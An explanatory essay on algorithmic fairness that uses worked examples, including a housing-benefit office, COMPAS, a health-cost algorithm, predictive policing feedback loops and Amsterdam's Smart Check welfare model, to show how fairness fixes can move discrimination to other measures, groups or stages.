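# Fairness fixes that move discrimination elsewhere, and the human benchmark for automated decisions

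## What counts as a fairness fix, and where unfairness can go

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on a trained statistical model treat people fairly. Researchers in educational testing were already working with similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*. Today banks, courts, employers and welfare offices sort people with models trained on records of past decisions. Much practical work goes into fairness fixes, which are deliberate changes to a model's data, training, threshold or output meant to reduce a measured gap between groups. A fix can close the gap it targets and still cause displacement, which is a rise in unfairness on another measure, for another group, or at another stage or time.

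Suppose caseworkers at a housing-benefit office choose which applications to check more closely, and they pick foreign nationals too often. A vendor offers a model to do the choosing. The model also flags foreign nationals too often, but it comes with a correction. The vendor's before-and-after figure for that correction is of very little use on its own. The office needs to compare the corrected model with both the uncorrected model and its own caseworkers, whose measured accuracy and unfairness are the human baseline, using the same applicants and measures each time. It also needs results for groups that the correction did not target, and it has to monitor what caseworkers do with the flags, because applicants are affected by the caseworkers' decisions.

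### From past cases to a flag

The office has files on past applications. Each holds facts (income, household size, months at the current address) and a label for how the case ended, such as whether an investigator found a serious error. A training procedure searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the facts. The rule then gives each new file a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an error is. The office picks a threshold and sends any application that scores above it to an investigator.

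The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification* shows that the best threshold for an accurate score is one half if a missed error and a needless investigation are equally bad. An office that thinks needless investigations are worse should set it higher.

### One table of 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Group B consists of foreign nationals, who are a protected group. This means they share a trait, such as sex, ethnicity or nationality, and law or ethics forbids treating people unfairly because of it. Suppose also that someone later checks every file properly, so we know the truth about everyone. Each applicant then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix.

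| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, error in the file) | 72 | 108 |
| False positives (flagged, no error) | 48 | 72 |
| False negatives (not flagged, error in the file) | 48 | 52 |
| True negatives (not flagged, no error) | 432 | 168 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

Everything else is calculated by division. The definitions below match those in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analyzes a real welfare model whose designers had to choose among these definitions.

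| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all with an error ÷ whole group | 120/600 = 20% | 160/400 = 40% |
| Share flagged (equal under statistical parity) | all flagged ÷ whole group | 120/600 = 20% | 180/400 = 45% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all without an error | 48/480 = 10% | 72/240 = 30% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 48/120 = 40% | 72/180 = 40% |
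| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 48/600 = 8% | 72/400 = 18% |

The last three rows count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals, so they lead to different conclusions about fairness. An honest applicant in group B is three times as likely to be investigated as one in group A, but 40% of flagged applicants in each group are honest. The names of these rates are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is the false discovery rate. That definition would hide the threefold difference.

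The same problem arose in a well-known American dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that many states and localities use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its makers instead compared defendants with the same score, and by that measure COMPAS was fair, because black and white defendants were equally likely to reoffend.

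What a flag leads to also matters. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, directs users to the false positive and false discovery rates when the action is punitive, and to the people the model missed when the action is meant to help. If the housing office used its flags to offer free assistance with the application form, a needless flag would do little harm. The concern would be people with an error whom the model missed. It misses 40% of those with an error in group A and about 33% in group B, so the same model with the same threshold would now put group A at a disadvantage.

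### A gap and a wrong are different things

All these differences are measured discrimination, meaning the size of the gap between groups on one chosen statistic. Whether anyone has been wronged is a separate question. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen points out that to discriminate, in the generic sense, is only to differentiate. The main accounts of when treating social groups differently is wrong are based on harm, disrespect or unequal social relations, and a confusion matrix doesn't measure any of these.

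A gap between groups can exist without anyone being wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* discusses an employer who dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. Far more women than men lose their jobs under this rule, and in most workplaces it looks indefensible. But suppose the employer is a fire department and the work really requires that height. On one view, the rule then wrongs nobody, because the danger of dropping it outweighs the disadvantage to women, even though the gap is just as wide. Whether the rule is wrong depends largely on whether the job really requires the height.

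Equal numbers can also hide unfairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that know auditors will count their interviews with minority candidates, so they invite enough of them but take less care to invite the best. The firms achieve statistical parity, but the strongest minority candidates still miss out on interviews. *Classification* describes a later effect of a similar practice. When a company hires carelessly from one group, those hires perform worse, and the whole group acquires a bad track record.

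Philosophers disagree about whether the gap between 10% and 30% in the invented table is unfair. Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, because a group with a higher base rate will tend to have a higher false positive rate even when everyone faces the same accurate score and the same threshold. If that counts as bias, nearly every predictive process is biased and the word is uninformative. Where a positive score brings a benefit, equalising the rates can also backfire, because it means raising the threshold for the group with the higher rate, so fewer of its members get the benefit.

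Brian Hedden gives a more radical example, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in which everyone holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads and the task is to predict who will get heads. Predicting heads whenever the chance is above 50% seems perfectly fair, yet Hedden can sort the coin-holders into two rooms so that the predictions violate most of the proposed fairness criteria. Critics reply that real social groups, unlike the people in the two rooms, often have a history of injustice between them. *Classification* adds that the mistakes harm somebody, and that people who are already badly off may bear more of that harm.

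Long seems right that the gap alone does not prove a wrong. It is still a good reason to look for the cause, which the table does not show. A spiteful caseworker or a long-standing difference in circumstances between the groups could each produce the same four numbers.

### Three places to intervene

A fix can change the training data, the training objective, or the output and its threshold. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that changed the data, 212 that changed the training and 56 that changed the output. Some publications did more than one of these.

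The earliest fixes are made to the data, before training. They change the records of past cases or, as in reweighting, make some cases count more than others. Any standard training procedure can then be used. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that altering the data can destroy legitimate patterns along with the unwanted ones.

Fixes to the objective add a penalty or constraint so that training balances accuracy against the gap between groups. They usually achieve the best trade-off, but they require access to the training process and tend to work only with particular kinds of model.

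Fixes to the output adjust a model's scores, decisions or thresholds without changing the model. An office can apply them to a model it bought and cannot inspect. The common objection is that they often openly set a different threshold for each group.

### Four ways for unfairness to move

**Another measure.** Suppose the vendor's correction raises the threshold for group B. The model now flags 120 people in that group, of whom 96 have an error in their file and 24 do not. The false positive rate in group B falls from 30% to 10%, the same as in group A, and the model catches 60% of the errors in each group. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken, is now 20% in group B and 40% in group A. The two groups had equal rates before the correction, which has therefore created a new disparity that disadvantages group A.

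The arithmetic leaves no way round this. Write *p* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate (the share of real errors that the model catches) and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

Both groups have *t* at 60% and *f* at 10%, so only *p* differs, and the formula gives 0.08/0.20 for group A and 0.06/0.30 for group B. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict is general, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved it independently. If base rates differ, a model that catches some errors and makes some false positives cannot have all three rates equal across groups: true positive, false positive and false discovery.

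Reducing bias on one definition does not always increase it on another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in comparing the trade-off between definitions to a game of whack-a-mole. The correction also narrowed the gap in the share flagged, from 25 percentage points to 10. A model that starts out badly on every measure can improve on all of them for a while, although it cannot end up equal on all of them.

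**Another group.** Say the office retrains the model on reweighted data instead and gets the same totals, with wrong flags falling from 120 to 72 across both groups. The number of women wrongly flagged nevertheless rises from 36 to 45. The retrained model relies less on months at the current address, which had counted against foreign nationals, and more on irregular working hours, which are more common among women in this office's population. Adding weights for sex may not solve the problem, because weights chosen for a second trait can undermine those chosen for the first, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*.

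**Lower quality for everyone.** The office could also equalise the false positive rates at 30% by sending extra applications from group A to the investigators until honest applicants there were as likely to be checked as those in group B. That would add 96 needless investigations and spare nobody. Few offices would knowingly choose this, which is called levelling down, but it would count as a success if the only target were closing the gap. A cruder fix, such as deleting an informative input, can raise the error rates of both groups.

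**Unfairness can move to a later stage or time.** Under the first correction, the model flags 120 people in each group, but the investigators cannot get through all 240 files. They open 110 from group B and 60 from group A, so the balance in the model's output is lost before the office contacts any applicant. If the opened files are typical of the flagged ones, the year's records will show errors for 22% of group B and 6% of group A. That ratio is nearly four to one, while the true ratio is two to one, and the office will train its next model on those records.

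## How past discrimination enters a trained model and grows there

The housing office's records exaggerate the difference between the two groups because of uneven investigation, even though nobody there falsified a file. Past discrimination can also enter a model through the labels, the outcome that designers choose to predict, and ordinary inputs that carry information about a protected trait. Training can then enlarge the difference, and so can acting on the model's output and feeding the results back into the model.

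### What the labels record

A label such as "serious error" records an investigator's judgement, even though it looks like a fact about the applicant. Suppose 100 citizens and 100 foreign nationals submit applications that look alike on paper, and 20 in each group contain a serious error. Investigators find all of these errors, but they also write "serious error" on some files that contain only a harmless slip, 2 from citizens and 10 from foreign nationals. The records now show serious errors in 22% of citizens' files and 30% of foreign nationals' files, and a model that fits these records well will give foreign nationals higher scores.

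The usual tests will not catch this bias, because developers normally check the model's predictions against held-back records whose labels have the same slant. Most fairness measures also miss it because they rely on those labels. If the model flags the 10 foreign nationals with harmless slips, the office will count them as true positives, and the false positive rate will look lower than it is. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it uses no labels, but without labels it cannot distinguish a real difference between groups from an invented one. Adding more records of the same kind makes the model's estimates more precise but does not remove the bias. Any model that learns from past investigations has this weakness, including Amsterdam's welfare model.

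### Cases nobody opened

The office learns whether a file contains an error only if someone investigates it. Similarly, a bank learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and an employer learns about performance only from people it hired. These gaps also make it hard to judge the human decision makers. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that when the selection is prejudiced against a group, a model trained on the resulting data can favor that group.

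In a hypothetical example, 400 applications look alike on paper, 200 from group A and 200 from foreign nationals (group B). Caseworkers phone every applicant, and 100 people in each group sound evasive. In each group, 25 of the evasive-sounding applicants have an error in their file, compared with 5 of the other 100, so the true error rate is 15% in both groups. The caseworkers investigate only the evasive-sounding applicants in group A, but they distrust foreign nationals and investigate all 200 of them. They don't record how anyone sounded. What a model learns from the resulting data depends on what its developers train it to predict.

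| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| An error, using investigated files only | 25/100 = 25% | 30/200 = 15% |
| An error, counting every uninvestigated file as clean | 25/200 = 12.5% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Whether caseworkers investigated | 100/200 = 50% | 200/200 = 100% |

In the top row, the prejudice has changed direction. The investigated files from group A come from people who sounded suspicious, while those from group B are an ordinary cross-section, so group B looks safer. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They use the example of police searches for contraband, and they proved that in their model more prejudice against a group never makes the predictions for that group harsher and can make them milder. In the other two rows, the trained model inherits the prejudice, which is the familiar result. Training on the human decision itself, as in the last row,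 is common in hiring.

Bias reversal requires that officials act on information missing from the data, discriminate by applying a lower bar to one group, and record outcomes accurately. Stereotyping may work differently, and investigators who mislabel harmless slips violate the last assumption. The top row is also unfair, because the two groups have the same true error rate but the model would now send too many people from group A to the investigators. Still, the result shows that knowing a caseworker was prejudiced is not enough to predict which group a model will disadvantage.

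### Predicting cost instead of illness

Labels can be accurate and complete and still measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the 2013–2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, which seems reasonable, since sick people's care generally costs more. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider it for anyone above the 55th percentile.

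The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Obermeyer and colleagues counted an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses among Black patients and 3.8 among White patients, a difference of 26.3%. This is because about $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several causes for the lower spending, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a score that accurately predicts spending also reflects unequal access to care.

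The researchers then trained three new models, changing only the target. This table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

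Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7%, and the group accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. People often quote a larger figure from the same study, which estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that swaps healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two are equally ill. The simulation uses each patient's actual number of illnesses, which is not available to any model in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what retraining could achieve.

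Doctors' discretion raised the Black share of enrolled patients only slightly, to 19.2% from the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a better label, which combined cost and health, without changing the training procedure. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients over white patients with the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

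### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

The health algorithm produced its disparity without any information on race. An input correlated with a protected trait is a proxy for it, and most datasets have many. Dialect can be a proxy in written text.

Suppose the housing office deletes nationality from its 1,000 files. Its records show errors for 40% of group B and 20% of group A, and within each group, recent movers have errors as often as everyone else. But 280 of the 400 people in group B (70%) moved within the past year, compared with 120 of the 600 in group A (20%). Across both groups, errors therefore appear in 136 of the 400 recent movers' files (34%) and 144 of the other 600 (24%). A model trained only on whether someone moved recently will give recent movers a risk score of 34% and everyone else 24%. The scores average 31% for group B and 26% for group A.

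Deletion has narrowed the gap from 20 points to 5. Each further proxy would bring some of it back, and a file with dozens of inputs might restore nearly all of it. Deletion has also introduced a new unfairness, because the 120 recent movers in group A now get higher scores for something that does not matter. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that a record of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing and that most other data have some bias too, so developers who insist on unbiased inputs may have to throw out everything.

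### From 66 to 34 to 100 to 0

A model can exaggerate the patterns in its training records as well as copy them. Suppose 66 of every 100 training pictures of people cooking show a woman and 34 show a man, and a model has to name the sex of a cook in a picture that offers no usable clue. If it always answers "woman", it is right 66 times out of 100. If it answers "woman" at random 66% of the time, it is right only about 55 times (0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55). Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours always answering "woman", which turns a split of 66 to 34 into 100 to 0. The model's score for "woman" may still be an accurate 0.66, because the exaggeration happens when the system turns that score into a single answer.

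Most pictures contain clues to the person's gender, which limits the effect. If 50 of 100 pictures are clear, the model correctly labels 33 women and 17 men in those, then labels the other 50 people as women, for a total of 83 women and 17 men.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found almost the same shift in a real model. The study used about 60,000 images covering 212 activities, and the model had to name both the activity and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Amplification was measured as the majority sex's share of the predictions for an activity minus its share of the training data. For cooking, where women were the majority, that is roughly 84 − 66 = 18 percentage points.

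Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 points across activities and 7.2 points where one sex already made up more than 70% of the training images. Fewer than half of the activities (45.75%) showed any amplification. But men fell from 40.2% of the people serving in the training images to 12.2% in the predictions, and rose from 87.8% to 100% of the people tuning something, such as an instrument.

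Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the model's predictions as a batch to keep the sex ratio for each activity close to the ratio in the training data. This reduced average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the share of male cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Even complete success would leave two female cooks for every male one, because that is the ratio in the training data.

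### When networks amplify and when they do not

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure ignores how common each group is overall and mixes up different kinds of error. A model can exaggerate the link between women and cooking either by labeling male cooks as women or by labeling women who are doing something else as cooking. Their replacement measures these two errors separately.

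Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used the new measure in a controlled experiment. They trained networks to sort small photographs into two classes, and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the photographs. Inversion is unrelated to what a photograph shows, so the researchers could choose how strongly group and class were linked. In one dataset they inverted 20% of the photographs in one class and 80% in the other.

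Amplification depended heavily on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Inverted images are easy to spot, and early in training the networks used inversion as a shortcut. They quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but stayed poor on the exceptions. As they learned to recognise the objects, amplification fell, then rose slightly at the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the object defined the group, their early predictions understated the link between group and class. The researchers also laid one picture over another and varied how visible each was. Again, amplification grew as the group became easier to see than the class.

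Hall and colleagues studied only images, with two classes and two groups, so their result may not carry over to benefit files. If it does, the housing office has reason to worry, because nationality is probably easier to infer from a file than a genuine error is.

Model size also mattered. Networks that were too small had to rely on the easy signal, while very large ones could pick up and use both the group and the class. The most accurate setting did not give the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may miss a simple way to reduce amplification. Finding it requires data on who belongs to which group, which many developers do not have or do not want to collect. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* by analysing a simple kind of regression mathematically. There may be an ideal training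 time or complexity penalty that avoids amplification, but some differences in error between groups remain however large the model gets.

### Measurements in current models

Studies of current language and image models usually compare the models' output with the real workforce instead of the training data. The results are easy to understand, but readers cannot tell from them whether a skew was already in the web text and pictures or grew during training.

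*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined the people that language models invented for 41 occupations. The models produced too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones, as expected from a system that favours the most likely answer. In the median occupation, where about 36% of American workers are women, the models' share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low.

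Further training can make this worse. Women are 21% of software developers in the United States, but *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that language models made only 8% of the developers in their answers female before fine-tuning. Two standard kinds of fine-tuning lowered this to 2% and 0%. The 0% came from direct preference optimisation, a common way of making models behave as their developers want, which trains them on pairs of better and worse answers. A method designed to correct the skew, by training on the whole distribution of answers, reduced it.

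Image models can distort the proportions even more, turning a slim male majority in an occupation into an overwhelming one. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) describes a test in which each model generated 100 images per occupation. In the US, women are 48% of scientists and 46% of cleaners, but they appeared in only 1% to 18% of the scientist images and 8% to 20% of the cleaner images, depending on the model.

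Not every model exaggerates existing imbalances. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared how far each image generator's output and the American workforce were from an even gender split. Gen-4 exaggerated the workforce's imbalance the most, by 43.81%, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 came closer to an even split than the workforce does.

Training can also skew a model toward women. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, prompted the open language model OLMo 3 to write stories about people with a given job and education. When the prompt left out the person's gender, the model chose a woman more often than workforce figures would suggest, except in heavily male jobs. Each training stage after the initial pass over large amounts of text raised the odds of a woman further, which someone checking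 only for too few women would have counted as progress.

A model can also give equal answers across groups and still contain the underlying association. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found a pattern inside several open models that tracks how expert the user seems to be. Gender, race and social class shifted this estimate even where the models' answers showed no gap. Altering the estimate directly changed the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task. A fairness fix that removes a gap from the answers might therefore leave the association in place, where it could affect decisions in situations nobody tested.

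### The urn and the patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. The officers then record crimes in the places they visit, and the software trains on those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

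Suppose the two districts are identical, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits in each. For historical reasons, the urn starts with 60 red balls for district A and 40 black balls for district B. Over the next 100 days the officer makes about 60 visits to A and 40 to B, which add 6 red balls and 4 black ones. The urn now holds 66 red and 44 black, still a 60 to 40 split. In a real run, luck would move the share around before it settled, but nothing would pull it towards the correct 50 to 50 split, so each year's records would appear to confirm the original imbalance.

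If officers find crime more often in one district than in the other, the imbalance grows. Suppose they find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B, and the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour. The table shows average results for rounds of 100 patrols, with the urn updated after each round.

| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Red balls added | Black balls added | Black share of the urn afterwards |
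|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 57% |
| 2 | 43 | 57 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 38 | 62 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 65% |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 68% |

For Ensign and colleagues, the goal is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime, which here means giving B two thirds of patrols. B's share in the urn passes two thirds in round 4, then reaches 77% after ten rounds and about 92% after a hundred. It overshoots because B has more crime per visit and also gets more visits.

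The researchers proved that in the long run the urn sends every patrol to the district with more crime, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. But with rates that close, this can take a very long time. Starting from the same 20 balls, a smoothed calculation puts the busier district's share at only about 73% after a million recorded crimes. For districts with nearly equal crime rates, the imbalance in the starting records may well be the bigger problem.

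The loop ran faster in a simulation based on Oakland, California, in which old records gradually dropped out of the urn. The two districts in the simulation had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. A proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents, which enter the records regardless of where officers patrol, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

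The remedy is to leave some of the crimes officers find out of the software's input, and to leave out a larger share from the places they visit most. The correction keeps each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In round 4 of the table, it keeps 65% of the 3.5 crimes found in A and 35% of the 13.1 found in B. This leaves about 2.3 and 4.6, the true ratio of one to two. A police force could do this without access to the software's code, because the correction changes only the input. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct values.

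All of this assumes that officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how many occur. If people in one district avoid calling the police, or officers there make arrests for things they would ignore elsewhere, the correction may not work.

Language and image models can create a longer loop, because their output ends up in later training data. *LLM Bias*, guidance published by the UK government, warns that this feedback reinforces the original discrimination, but it gives no measurements. Simple arithmetic suggests that the growth depends heavily on how the models produce their output. Suppose an image model follows the proportions in its training data half the time and draws the more common gender the other half. If 66% of the cooks in its training pictures are women, 83% of the cooks it draws will be women. A second model trained only on those pictures will draw about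 92% women, and a third about 96%. If the models always followed their training proportions, the share would drift but stay around 66% on average, as it does in the urn with two identical districts. Adding new pictures of real people would slow the growth, much as residents' reports do for the patrols.

### When the model is less biased than its sources

Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that a model can be fairer than the people who produced its data. The mechanism is the same tendency to pick the most likely answer that turned a 66 to 34 split into 100 to 0.

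In Cowgill's theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Suppose candidates with unusual backgrounds pass the interview 60% of the time and conventional candidates 30%. The recruiter prefers conventional candidates, but mood, the weather or a football result sometimes tips the choice, and the unusual candidate gets the interview in 40% of cases. The records show a success only if a candidate was interviewed and passed. Unusual candidates therefore have a recorded success in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases and conventional ones in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. A model that picks whoever is likelier to succeed will choose the unusual candidate every time, compared with the recruiter's 40%.

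If the recruiter favors the conventional candidate more consistently and gives the unusual candidate only 20% of the interviews, the success rates become 12% for the unusual candidate and 24% for the conventional one. The model will then choose the conventional candidate every time, which makes it worse than the recruiter, who at least gave the better candidate an occasional chance. With these pass rates, the model switches to the conventional candidate once the unusual candidate's share of interviews falls below one third.

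The inconsistency can also come from differences between recruiters. If a firm assigns applications at random to recruiters with different prejudices, the model can average those prejudices out, because each candidate turned down by one recruiter resembles somebody whom another let through. The model cannot average out a prejudice that all the recruiters share and apply every time.

Even in the good case, the model's estimates remain biased. In the records, the unusual candidates' advantage is 24 to 18, but the true figure is 60 to 30. The two would match only if the recruiter had chosen at random. Cowgill also shows that if the interviewers bias the labels by marking unusual candidates down, then beyond a certain point no amount of inconsistency will help.

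Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications, generally leaving out names and demographic data, to predict who would get a job offer. The model then overrode the human screeners' decisions for a random selection of applicants. Candidates the model selected but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates both would have selected. The interviewers did not know whether the model or a screener had selected a candidate. The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. As the theory predicts, the benefits came mainly from candidates whom screeners had usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

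This is good evidence for the effect, but it comes from one job at one location of one company. Cowgill warns that screeners may be inconsistent enough about grades or college subjects for a model to correct their bias, but that their bias about race or gender may be too uniform to correct this way. It is also hard to tell from a model whether it has corrected bias or copied it. A model that gives inexperience a negative weight can still help inexperienced candidates if human screeners penalised inexperience more. A close fit to past decisions, which developers usually take as a good sign, can mean that the screeners were consistently prejudiced and the model has copied them.

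Handing the decision to a model also ends the accidental experiments, because the model makes the same choice every time. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, propose making the experiments deliberate. Ordinary hiring models select from groups with a proven track record. Theirs also gives weight to a candidate's upside potential, so that the firm learns about groups it has rarely hired from. More simply, the housing office could investigate a small random sample of applications every month, whatever their scores. The office would then learn about the files it now never opens, although investigators could still write "serious error" on a harmless slip.

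## Closing a gap on one measure: the Amsterdam welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to build a screening model, called Smart Check, that avoided these faults. Work began in 2019 and stopped in 2023 after a trial on live applications. The city gave journalists its code, its internal documents and several versions of the model. European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. In Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists say they know of no earlier arrangement like this.

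### What the city wanted

A caseworker reads each welfare application in Amsterdam and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, call the applicant in for a meeting and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

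Officials wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first review. They hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. They also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform the caseworkers. They projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check's model was an explainable boosting machine, which builds a score mainly by adding a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised it. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and they tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postal codes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, that threshold would have suited an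 office that considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error (0.56 ÷ 0.44).

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. These files also differed from the applications the model would later screen. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

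A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's criticism, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the experiment. The council argued that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

### The first model

Officials had to decide which gap between groups mattered. The City of Amsterdam gave its developers a decision tree for this in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), taken from the Aequitas toolkit. For a punitive step such as an investigation, developers using the tree choose the false positive rate if they worry most about people with nothing wrong in their files, the false discovery rate if they worry most about the people flagged, and the false positive share if they are concerned with everyone in a group,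 whatever their files contain.

The city chose the false positive share for Smart Check because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The statistic is also easy to collect because it requires only the size of each group and the number of people wrongly flagged, so nobody has to find out how many errors the model missed.

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports published the fullest figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last column of the table below divides the non-Dutch figure by the Dutch one.

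| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

Non-Dutch applicants did 29% worse than Dutch ones on the city's chosen measure and 70% worse on the false positive rate, but better on the false discovery rate.

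The difference between 29% and 70% comes entirely from the denominators. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of a group with nothing wrong in their files. This was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones, so the base rates were about 47% and 60%. When a group has a smaller proportion of honest applicants, the model can wrongly flag a smaller proportion of the group, so the false positive share can be low even when each honest member runs a high risk of being flagged. If the city had equalised the false positive shares at these base rates, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely as an honest Dutch one to face an investigation. Officials had good reasons for choosing the false positive share, but of the two measures on which non-Dutch applicants were worse off, it showed the smaller gap.

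Data scientists on another City of Amsterdam team chose a different measure, the false positive rate, to check a model that helped enforcement staff find illegal holiday rentals. They chose it because an investigation burdens people and should happen only when necessary. They accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The first Smart Check model would have failed that test badly on the false positive rate, failed narrowly on the false positive share, and passed on the false discovery rate.

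### The caseworkers' own bias

The city also checked whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which organisations rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers were biased too, in the opposite direction. They wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

The bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described may connect the two patterns. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the model would have learned to rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. If caseworkers also sent women on weaker grounds, the model would have learned to rate women as lower risk too, and would have flagged too many men.

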